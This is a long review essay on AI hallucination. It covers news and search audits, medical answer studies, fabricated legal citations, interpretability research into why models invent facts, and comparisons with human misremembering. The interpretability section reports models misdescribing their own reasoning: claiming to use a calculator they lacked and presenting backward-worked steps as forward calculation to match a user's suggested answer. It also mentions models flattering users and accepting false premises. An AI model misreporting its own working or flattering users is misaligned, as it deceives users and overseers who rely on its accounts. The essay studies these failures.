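The audit's main strength is its graders, who knew the stories and could recognise when a source from their own newsroom had been misused. However, their employers were in dispute with the companies whose products they were grading. The EBU uses the results to argue that publishers need more control over their content, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada is among the organisations suing OpenAI. The grading also involved judgement. In one published example, ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience" where the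 source had "preparation", a much smaller matter than an invented quotation.

The journalists did not grade any human-written answers by the same rules. A reporter with a few minutes to answer "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" might also leave out context or present an opinion as fact. Unlike the blind comparisons of human and model summaries, the audit can't show whether 45% is worse than a competent person's rate.

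### Claims in Google's search summaries

Google's AI Overviews reach far more people than any chatbot the broadcasters tested. They are short summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A version of Gemini writes them from web pages that it cites. Google reports more than two billion users and says Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might".

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested that statement in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States and collected 7,583 Overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split these into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of every page the Overview cited. Two people checked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98.

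| Verdict | Share of claims | Example from an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Omitted: no cited page contains the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. (The cited pages name other sellers.) |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (It loops around the Moon without entering orbit.) |
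| Ambiguous: cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a film from 2024. (One page gives 2023.) |

The omitted claims are extrinsic errors and the contradicted ones are intrinsic. The ambiguous claims aren't necessarily errors, since the Overview may have followed the right page, but Xu and colleagues count them among the 11% of claims they classify as unsupported.

An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so although 11% of claims failed the check, 58% of Overviews had at least one that did. The broadcasters' 45% is a rate per answer, so comparing it with the 11% does not show that Overviews are four times as reliable.

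The 11% is probably too high because, as Xu and colleagues explain, their software didn't read pages on social media and video sites such as YouTube, which Overviews often cite. Of the 9,449 claims marked as omitted or contradicted, 5,658 came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all those claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is generous, and it is too generous for the contradicted claims. Even if a YouTube video supported such a claim, the claim would still conflict with another cited page. Under the study's definitions, it would become ambiguous and still count as unsupported. If the assumption is applied only to the omitted claims, the minimum is about 6.7%.

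Some other failures came from the timing of the check. Fewer than half of the claims in the "Climate" category passed, mostly because people were searching for the weather. The Overview gave a temperature from Google's live data, but the forecast had changed by the time the software fetched the cited page hours or days later. Searches for school closures had the same problem. However, climate searches produced only 128 of the 7,583 Overviews, so they can't have raised the overall failure rate by much. A true rate between 5% and 11% is consistent with all of this evidence.

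Better sources would not obviously reduce errors. Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited sites and whether the claims matched them. *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit by the company Forum AI of chatbots' news answers before the American midterm elections, reports a similar result. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error, compared with 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini and 43% for Grok.

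### Medical questions

Health was the most faithful category in the study by Xu and colleagues, with 95% of claims supported, but that category included only 74 Overviews. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested more health questions and got a much worse result. In September 2026 they gave Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and 96% produced an Overview.

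The researchers used a program called HallOumi to check each statement against the pages cited for it. It classified 47% of the statements it could check as supported. People who checked a sample of its verdicts classified more statements as supported than HallOumi did, and correcting for this difference raises the estimate to 57%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Another fifth of all the statements were factual claims with no citation.

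In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. This is familiar folk advice, so the model may have supplied it from its training text. A parent would have no reason to suspect that the linked medical pages didn't recommend it.

Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the 11% partly to harder questions and a different checker. HealthBench questions average 44 words, far longer than a typical search. The two teams also judged support differently. Xu and colleagues passed a claim if any page cited in the Overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages attached to that statement. A true statement with the wrong link could pass the first check but fail the second. The stricter standard better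 matches how a reader checks a sentence by clicking its link.

Physicians wrote marking criteria for each HealthBench question, which allowed the researchers to measure factuality separately from faithfulness. GPT-4.1 marked the Overviews after a check showed that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Omissions accounted for most of the lost accuracy points. The criteria may be harsh on short summaries because they were written for longer chatbot answers.

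Physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or harmful statement to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22% of the Overviews for those questions contained one. The Overviews did better in emergencies, when 95% advised seeking care with appropriate urgency.

Overviews whose statements matched their citations were no more likely to be medically accurate than those whose statements did not (correlation 0.01), and Overviews without any citations scored about the same as the rest. One explanation is that Gemini wrote the answers largely from what it had learned in training and the system added links afterwards, in which case the links would not show where an answer came from. Agnoli and colleagues could not test this against alternatives, such as cited pages being out of date. Whatever the explanation, a reader who finds that an Overview matches its links learns little about whether its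 medical advice is sound.

### The same questions every day

An audit that asks each question once can't show whether a user would get the same answer on another day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), describes mixed results. The chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions.

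The errors were less obvious than invented quotations. Some chatbots presented an old figure or policy as current. Others left out necessary caveats, especially where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and gave one nation's rule as if it applied throughout the United Kingdom. Such overgeneralisation can mislead people about what benefits they can claim or what identification they need to vote. In a few cases the answers were inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

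The questions were fixed in advance and mostly concerned settled policy, but chatbots do worse with new rumours. In August, Full Fact (2026) had reported that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction.

Users can also introduce errors. In *Can you trust AI?*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT did not correct the figure and gave confident advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules.

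### Invented cases in court

Courts are one of the few places where people routinely check references. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six court decisions made up by ChatGPT. When the court asked about the cases, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions dating from that year. The database listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026. The company Vaquill reported the latest count, 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American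 decisions. The database grew by about five decisions a day in 2026, with little change between the first part of the year and the summer.

These figures are weak evidence of how often models invent cases. More people now use AI for legal work, judges have learned to look for fakes, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text but no fakes. The steady rise is therefore compatible with Illingworth's impression that invented references have become rare. Charlotin's database also omits fakes that no court noticed and includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

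Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people involved have no lawyer, but professionals make the same mistake. In November 2026 *The Guardian*, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have chosen to consult a chatbot. A barrister's separate count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases a few days earlier.

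Invented references are far more numerous in research, where fewer people check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references added in 2025 were to works that do not exist. These invented references were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI help, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

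### What readers believe

In a BBC survey published alongside the broadcasters' audit, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Of the adults surveyed, 42% said they would trust the original news outlet less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Survey answers don't measure what people notice. The EBU cites American research in which only 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. Agnoli and colleagues cite studies suggesting that citations make readers trust an answer more, and that few readers of AI Overviews open the cited links. If both findings hold, links that don't support the text are especially harmful, because they raise readers' trust and most readers won't open them to check.

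One experiment is more reassuring about the overall effect. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) tested what people in Britain believed about political issues before and after they researched them with either a chatbot or a web search. According to a report on AI trends by the UK's AI Security Institute, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by the same amount in both groups. This held for all four issues, even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be persuasive.

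The participants came from one country and used a handful of models for short sessions. Unlike the audits, however, the experiment compared chatbot use with what people would otherwise have done. It measured whether participants ended up with true beliefs about the issues, but someone can learn a correct fact from a chatbot and still be misled about who said it.

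## What happens inside a model when it makes something up

A student who bluffs in an exam knows that they don't know the answer. Audits and benchmarks examine only a language model's output, so they can't show whether the model is in any comparable state when it invents a fact. Researchers who have the model's parameters can also examine every number it computes to produce the next token. They have found an internal sign that accompanies many invented answers, but the computations behind other false answers look almost the same as those behind true ones.

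### Finding a direction and pushing along it

A model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. Researchers regard the feed-forward networks as the main store of facts learned in training.

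A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If questions about familiar subjects tend to produce points in one region and questions about unfamiliar subjects produce points in another, the line between the centres of the two groups gives a direction linked to familiarity. At this stage the link is only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects the output, researchers add some of it to the model's activity while the model writes, which they call steering:

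h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the direction, and α sets how hard to push and which way. If the answers change as predicted, the direction has a causal effect on them.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, used this method to study invented facts about unknown things. They wrote 1,510 questions in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and law. Some questions named real things. Others named things the researchers had made up, such as "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", and they searched the web to make sure these did not exist. The researchers recorded Llama 3's activity at layer 14 at the end of each question, before the model began its answer.

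A simple classifier could usually tell from this activity whether a question was about something real or made up. When trained on seven categories and tested on the eighth, it was right 92.5% to 100% of the time. The signal did not come from the name alone, since a classifier trained on questions about a name's last letter or whether the name rhymed with another word did little better than chance on the original questions.

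The researchers then steered the model with a direction taken from the celebrity questions. Without steering, Llama 3 listed headaches and facial pain among the early signs of the invented disorder. Steering one way made it reply that no such disorder existed, and steering the opposite way made it invent different symptoms. Moderate steering reduced invention across the categories and mostly left the model willing to answer questions about real things, but strong steering made it deny knowledge of those too. The method also worked on two Qwen models and, less cleanly, on Falcon-Mamba, which doesn't use attention. The signal was clearer in the larger Qwen model, but two sizes are only weak evidence about much bigger models.

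Ardoin and colleagues describe the direction as one for confabulation, but they derived it by contrasting real things with made-up ones, not true answers with false ones. The difference matters because a model can also invent facts about real, familiar things. In one of their examples, the unsteered model said that Hangzhou's airport, which is real, serves over 1.5 million passengers a day. That would be about 550 million a year, roughly five times the traffic of the world's busiest airport.

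Their check on side effects has a similar gap. The language model that judged the answers checked whether they gave information or admitted ignorance, not whether the information was correct, so steering could have made answers about real things less accurate without anyone noticing. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports such a case. Switching off 200 internal components seemed to change how well a model decided when to decline. The researchers then had Claude check the answers and found that wrong answers about known subjects had risen from 62% to 77% and right ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

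### How a familiar name can switch off caution

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism that helps explain why a model declines some questions and invents answers to others. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate its feed-forward networks with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They could then trace which features strengthened or weakened others and test the result in the original model. For example, Claude correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but answered Sacramento when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones.

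The researchers applied the method to a question about Michael Batkin, a name Claude did not recognise. When they gave Claude the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, with no chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a chat question, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow Claude to answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave an uncertain reply.

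The same mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

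This would explain why Fan and colleagues found wrong answers about obscure real papers and artworks, which may be just familiar enough to suppress the default. It could also explain some invented references, since a model can recognise an author without knowing what that author wrote.

This account is incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only when they were very large. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. The balance between answering and declining may also have shifted since 2024. The steep fall in the hallucination rate of Google's models suggests that developers can now train models to decline far more often, although nobody has shown that they did so by strengthening this mechanism.

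A willingness to go along with the user may push a model the other way, toward inventing an answer. Asking which sport Michael Batkin plays assumes that he plays one. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons associated with hallucination and found that amplifying them also made models more likely to accept false premises, flatter users and follow harmful instructions. It traces these neurons to pretraining, as the theory of Kalai and colleagues would suggest. One interpretation is that invention is partly a form of over-compliance. A weaker one is that the neurons serve several functions, as most neurons in these models do, and that amplifying them disturbs all of those functions.

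### False answers that look true from the inside

If familiarity suppresses caution, some false answers should be hard to distinguish from true ones inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 factual questions, such as where a person was born. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

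A large change means that the answer depended on the name. Cheang and colleagues call a false answer of this kind an associated hallucination. Their example is a model stating that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that texts often mention alongside him. If the change is small, the model would have said much the same about anyone, and they call the false answer an unassociated hallucination. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

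| | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers, least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers, most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Detection score against correct answers | – | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |

The detection score is the same kind of measure as the discrimination scores Yona and colleagues reviewed, so a score of 0.5 is chance level. Existing methods detected unassociated errors well, but some did no better than chance on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

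The argument is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by how much each depended on the name and then found that the most dependent ones resembled successful recall. But they found the same resemblance in measurements they had not used for sorting, such as the strength of the activity at the name itself. The boundary between the two groups is also somewhat arbitrary. It is the average change for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it.

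Associated errors made up 16% of Llama 3's errors overall but 29% of those about the most-viewed subjects, so they may matter more in everyday use than one would expect from the overall share. They resemble the errors that Hu and colleagues attribute to frequent associations, and the high-confidence falsehoods that Guo and Li predicted. Internal signals are still useful. In Kim and colleagues' tests, they detected persistent errors better than doubt in the wording did.

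These results bear on whether a model that invents something is lying, since a liar has to believe that the statement is false. In the Obama example, a detector finds little or nothing to distinguish the answer from a true one, so there is no evidence that the model is hiding a truth it knows. The invented disorder is a harder case because Llama 3's activity marked the subject as unfamiliar before the answer began, and the model described the symptoms anyway. This is more than simple ignorance, since the model's activity contained information that could have prevented the error. However, marking a subject as unfamiliar is not the same as believing that headaches are the wrong symptom, and a signal that researchers can read may have little influence on what the model writes. None of these experiments tested whether the model produced the answer in order to mislead.

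### Copying from a source and recalling from training

When a model misreports a text in its prompt, unfamiliarity with the facts is a less likely cause, because the text supplies them. In these cases, researchers have found that the text competes with what the model learned in training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined responses, including news summaries, in which Llama 2 7B contradicted or went beyond an accurate, relevant source. People had labelled the errors.

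They calculated two scores:

- **Use of the source.** Attention consists of many separate units called heads. For each head, the researchers took the tenth of the source tokens to which it gave the most weight and measured how closely their average representation matched the word being written.
- **Use of stored knowledge.** For each feed-forward network, they measured how much it changed the model's prediction of the next token.

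In responses with errors, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had a lower source score than in correct responses, and the later feed-forward networks changed the predictions more. Further analysis suggested that the heads had usually found the right part of the source, but that the model lost the information while generating the answer. The researchers also added noise to the heads that specialise in copying, and amplified the later feed-forward networks. These changes affected the probability of correct responses more than the same changes elsewhere in the model.

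The second score is a loose measure of stored knowledge because it counts any change that a feed-forward network makes to the prediction, including changes to grammar or style. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies. A detector combining the two achieved values between 0.73 and 0.82 at separating faithful from unfaithful responses across three Llama models, where 0.5 is chance. The competition therefore seems to account for some of the errors, but not all of them.

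Newer work shows more precisely how a text can override a model's memory. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave seven open models a short text that contradicted a fact the models knew, such as by crediting a painting to the wrong artist. They then asked about the painting, identifying it by name or with a picture. An answer that followed the text was faithful to the text but false. The table shows how often the models instead named the artist they had learned in training.

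| Model | Painting named | Painting shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26% | 75% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 37% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 24% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 15% | 24% |

The researchers examined the mechanism in the smaller model of each family. When they blocked the name's tokens from attending to the text, the models shifted towards the stored answer. The shift largely disappeared when they also restored the feed-forward networks' normal output. So reading the text usually suppresses recall as well as adding a competing answer. A picture takes more layers to identify, so recall is already under way before the text can suppress it. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly helped.

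The type of fact also mattered. Even when the question used only names, the models kept their stored answer in at most 7% of cases about a celebrity's birth year, but in 2% to 91% of cases about the country a building stands in. Paraselli and colleagues also found that larger models did not consistently do better. The larger Gemma model had almost no gap between names and pictures, but the larger Qwen and Ministral models still had one.

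More recent commercial models rarely ignore a single clear sentence. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false statement before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the statement came from a "new source", the rates fell to 85% and 84%, and the models followed the statement less often on well-known subjects. Departing from the statement wasn't unfaithful here, because the prompt did not ask what the source said. When a prompt told the models to use only the document, they nearly always did.

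Jeripity Venkata measured answers, not internal activity, so the study can't show that these models use the mechanism found in the smaller ones. It does suggest that when a short text states a point plainly, few errors about that point come from the model sticking with what it remembers over what the text says. This finding doesn't extend to long documents, where the model has to pick out the relevant sentence from thousands of others.

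Not every error about a source involves stored knowledge. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes failures in which the prompt contains the answer and the model represents it correctly internally but outputs something else. Claude Opus 4.6's miscount in its abstract of Liu and colleagues' paper could be an error of this kind, but nobody has examined the model's internals to check. None of these experiments isolates overgeneralisation, in which a model may copy the drug and the result correctly but generalise the result too broadly. This could come from a stylistic habit learned from other summaries, which a test of conflicting facts would miss.

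### What models report about their own working

Asking the model why it made an error is unlikely to establish the cause. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

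The model's explanation describes the method taught in schools. Part of it is close to the truth, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign of carrying. They attribute the mismatch to training, which adjusted the model's parameters until its answers were right, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people write. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the calculation. The false explanation fits the definition of confabulation well because it plausibly fills a gap in what the model can report. People also give false accounts of their reasons.

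Models can also misdescribe their working as they solve a problem. When Claude was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly, it said it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no trace of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. In another version, the prompt included an answer the user had supposedly worked out by hand. Claude worked backwards from that answer to find a cosine that would produce it, then presented the steps as if it had worked forwards. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its actual calculation, and a misleading suggestion did not change the result.

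These are a few selected examples from one older model, so we can't infer from them how often models misreport their reasoning. But they do show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. If Illingworth had asked Claude where the 27% came from, its reply would also have been generated text, and could have been just as wrong.

Training can improve a model's reports about the limits of its knowledge, but the improvement seems to depend on how well its internal activity distinguishes errors from correct recall. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions it had answered wrongly while keeping its correct answers. When trained on unassociated errors, the model learned to decline 82% of questions of that kind, but when trained on associated errors, where its activity closely resembled successful recall, it declined only 33%.

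## How people misremember, misquote and exaggerate

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that people confabulate too, so such errors do not set language models apart. In his view, both brains and models rebuild what they have learned from the strengths of their connections instead of looking up a stored record, and the result can be detailed and plausible but wrong. One of his examples is John Dean, a lawyer to President Richard Nixon, who testified confidently about conversations that had gone quite differently from how he described them.

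The comparison with Dean suits questions that a model answers from memory. It suits summaries less well, because Dean had no transcript in front of him. A better comparison for summaries is with people who can reread a source while they write about it, such as researchers who cite a paper or press officers who announce one.

### Remembering without a record

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described this kind of reconstruction in *Remembering* (1932). He asked people to read a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" and write it out from memory several times, in some cases months or years later. Their versions grew shorter and more conventional. For example, canoes became boats and seal hunting became fishing.

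Bartlett published examples rather than error rates, and he did not press his participants to be accurate. When Gauld and Stephenson used the same story in 1967, strict instructions to be accurate removed almost half of the usual errors. Some of Bartlett's participants may therefore have known they were guessing.

Dean's testimony can be checked more exactly. In June 1973 he told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings he had attended while the White House was hiding its part in the Watergate burglary. He had prepared his 245-page statement without notes or a diary, using newspaper cuttings to jog his memory, and some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had been recording conversations in his office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared the testimony with the transcripts of two meetings, the only transcripts he had that appeared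 to be unedited.

The earlier meeting took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted seven people but no senior officials. According to Dean, Nixon asked him to sit down, praised his work and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean said he replied that others deserved the credit and that the matter might yet unravel. None of this appears in the opening of the transcript, and later in the meeting Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down". Nixon did eventually compliment him on "putting your fingers in the leaks", a striking phrase that Dean left out of his testimony. But Dean was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up, which was the point that mattered most to the committee.

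Dean's account of the first hour of the other meeting, on 21 March 1973, was much more accurate. He had spent most of that hour delivering a prepared report, which he probably went over again afterwards. Even so, he embellished his best-known line. He had told Nixon that there was a growing cancer close to the presidency, but he told the senators he had warned that it would kill the president unless somebody removed it.

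Nixon also said several times that day that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered these remarks as coming from a meeting eight days earlier. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair to make the remark to his chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, but the transcript of that meeting contains no such remark. Neisser used the word "repisodic" for memories like this, which seem to record one event but represent a series of similar ones.

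Dean thus often misreported the conversation he was describing while still giving a factual account of the cover-up. Models make a comparable error when they attach a true statement to the wrong paper. Dean remembered what he had rehearsed or heard many times, and models are likewise most accurate on facts that recur in their training text. But Dean's errors tended to make him look more important or far-sighted than he had been, a bias with no obvious counterpart when a model summarises somebody else's paper.

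Questioning had mixed effects on Dean. When Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had really said that nobody in the White House had been indicted, Dean conceded, "I can't recall it." But when Baker kept asking for exact words, Dean reported a compliment that Nixon had not given him in that form and agreed that it was "close to the exact language". Neisser thinks the exchange may have made Dean more credible overall.

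Dean is one witness, and Neisser guessed that ambition and high stakes made him reconstruct more than most people would. Other people make similar errors, though. In *Autobiographical misremembering*, survey respondents asked about public events and names from the 1930s to the 1980s gave some wrong answers that they seemed to have reconstructed around a theme. Neither study gives an error rate that can be compared with a model's.

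### Invented reasons

People also invent explanations of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everybody denied that it had mattered.

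Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to know that an explanation was false. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen picture and asked them to explain the choice. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to hand over the other picture instead. People noticed at most 26% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they often justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. They sounded as certain as when they explained a real choice.

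Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 looks much the same to an observer, but the published examples from Claude are too few and too selectively chosen to compare with the 26%.

### Two kinds of clinical confabulation

In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished two kinds of confabulation in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease: spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked confabulation, which is a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. He noted that the provoked kind resembled the mistakes healthy people make when they recall a story after a long delay, and regarded it as a normal response to a weak memory.

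*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turns this distinction into measurements for language models. It uses three:

- **Entropy**, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, −Σ p log p. Low entropy stands in for confident delivery.
- **An elaboration ratio**, which stands in for how much of a story the model builds around its answer.
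- **The gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence**, which stands in for a failure to monitor itself.

The researchers used these to sort 200 responses to trivia questions into six categories. The sorting agreed well with 50 examples labelled by hand (a score of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). All the responses came from a very small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. With its reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66% (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked).

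The profile is useful because an accuracy score does not show how a model responds to questions it can't answer. The clinical labels fit less well. Every trivia response answers a direct question, so a clinician might call all of these confabulations provoked. Entropy is also a doubtful measure of delivery, since a model can assign nearly all the probability for the next word to "perhaps". The result also does not mean that reasoning generally makes models confabulate more, because Fan and colleagues found that it usually lowered error rates in far more capable models.

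### Misreporting a source that is at hand

Researchers can check a paper before they cite it, but they often misreport it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical texts with the sources cited for them. It calls these claims quotations, even when they paraphrase the source. Of 32,074 quotations, an estimated 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% were seriously wrong, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. Nearly all of the texts appeared before ChatGPT, so people made these errors with little or no help from chatbots.

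People's mistakes in citing sources look similar to those of language models. One author stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact short-term memory span and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Another made a minor error, writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The rate of such errors has not measurably changed since the 1980s.

The 16.9% figure is rough. Results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly produce a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Many researchers also counted it as an error to cite a review for a finding that came from another paper, even if the finding was correct. In 22 studies, Baethge and Jergas had to estimate how many quotations the original researchers had checked. The error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the rest. This adjustment also explains why accuracy appears to have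 improved since Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, which put the error rate at 25.4%. The newer method gives 17.0% for the same 28 studies.

University press releases are closer to the summaries people request from chatbots. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they announced and with 668 resulting news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if, compared with the article, it gave more direct advice, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or went further in applying animal research to people. For example, a release might say that wine increases the risk of cancer when the article reported only that wine drinkers had higher cancer rates.

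*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of texts containing exaggeration, with the original result before the slash and the replication result after it.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if the release did not |
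|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% / 51% | 58% / 49% | 17% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% / 27% | 81% / 82% | 18% / 16% |
| Animals to people | 36% / 21% | 86% / 72% | 10% / 9% |

Most of the exaggeration in news about causal claims and animal research was already in the press release, so journalists deserve less of the blame than they usually get. The results for exaggerated advice did not hold up. Bratton and colleagues suspect the definition of exaggeration is the problem, because it counts a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate as exaggeration if a press officer added it. Checking a language model's output only against its source has the same drawback.

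The figures for causal claims also depend on which changes in wording count as exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues treated "might increase the risk" as stronger than "linked to", but later research found that readers do not reliably distinguish the two. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, therefore counted only claims that one thing causes or can cause another. Under a similar rule, the rate for 2011 falls from 33% to 19%. They also found that about 40% of the journal articles based on correlations already made a causal claim, so a press release faithful to one of those articles would have repeated the claim.

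Neither British comparison found that exaggerated press releases attracted significantly more news coverage, but a Dutch study did.

In 2005 the American journalism researcher Scott Maier reported on a survey of people who had served as sources for stories in 14 newspapers. They found at least one error in 61% of the stories. Some of these errors were matters of judgement, such as misplaced emphasis, and a source may object to a fair story. Both this figure and the broadcasters' 45% for AI assistants are shares of items judged faulty by people with an interest in the result, but the two groups applied different standards.

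### Retelling the same text

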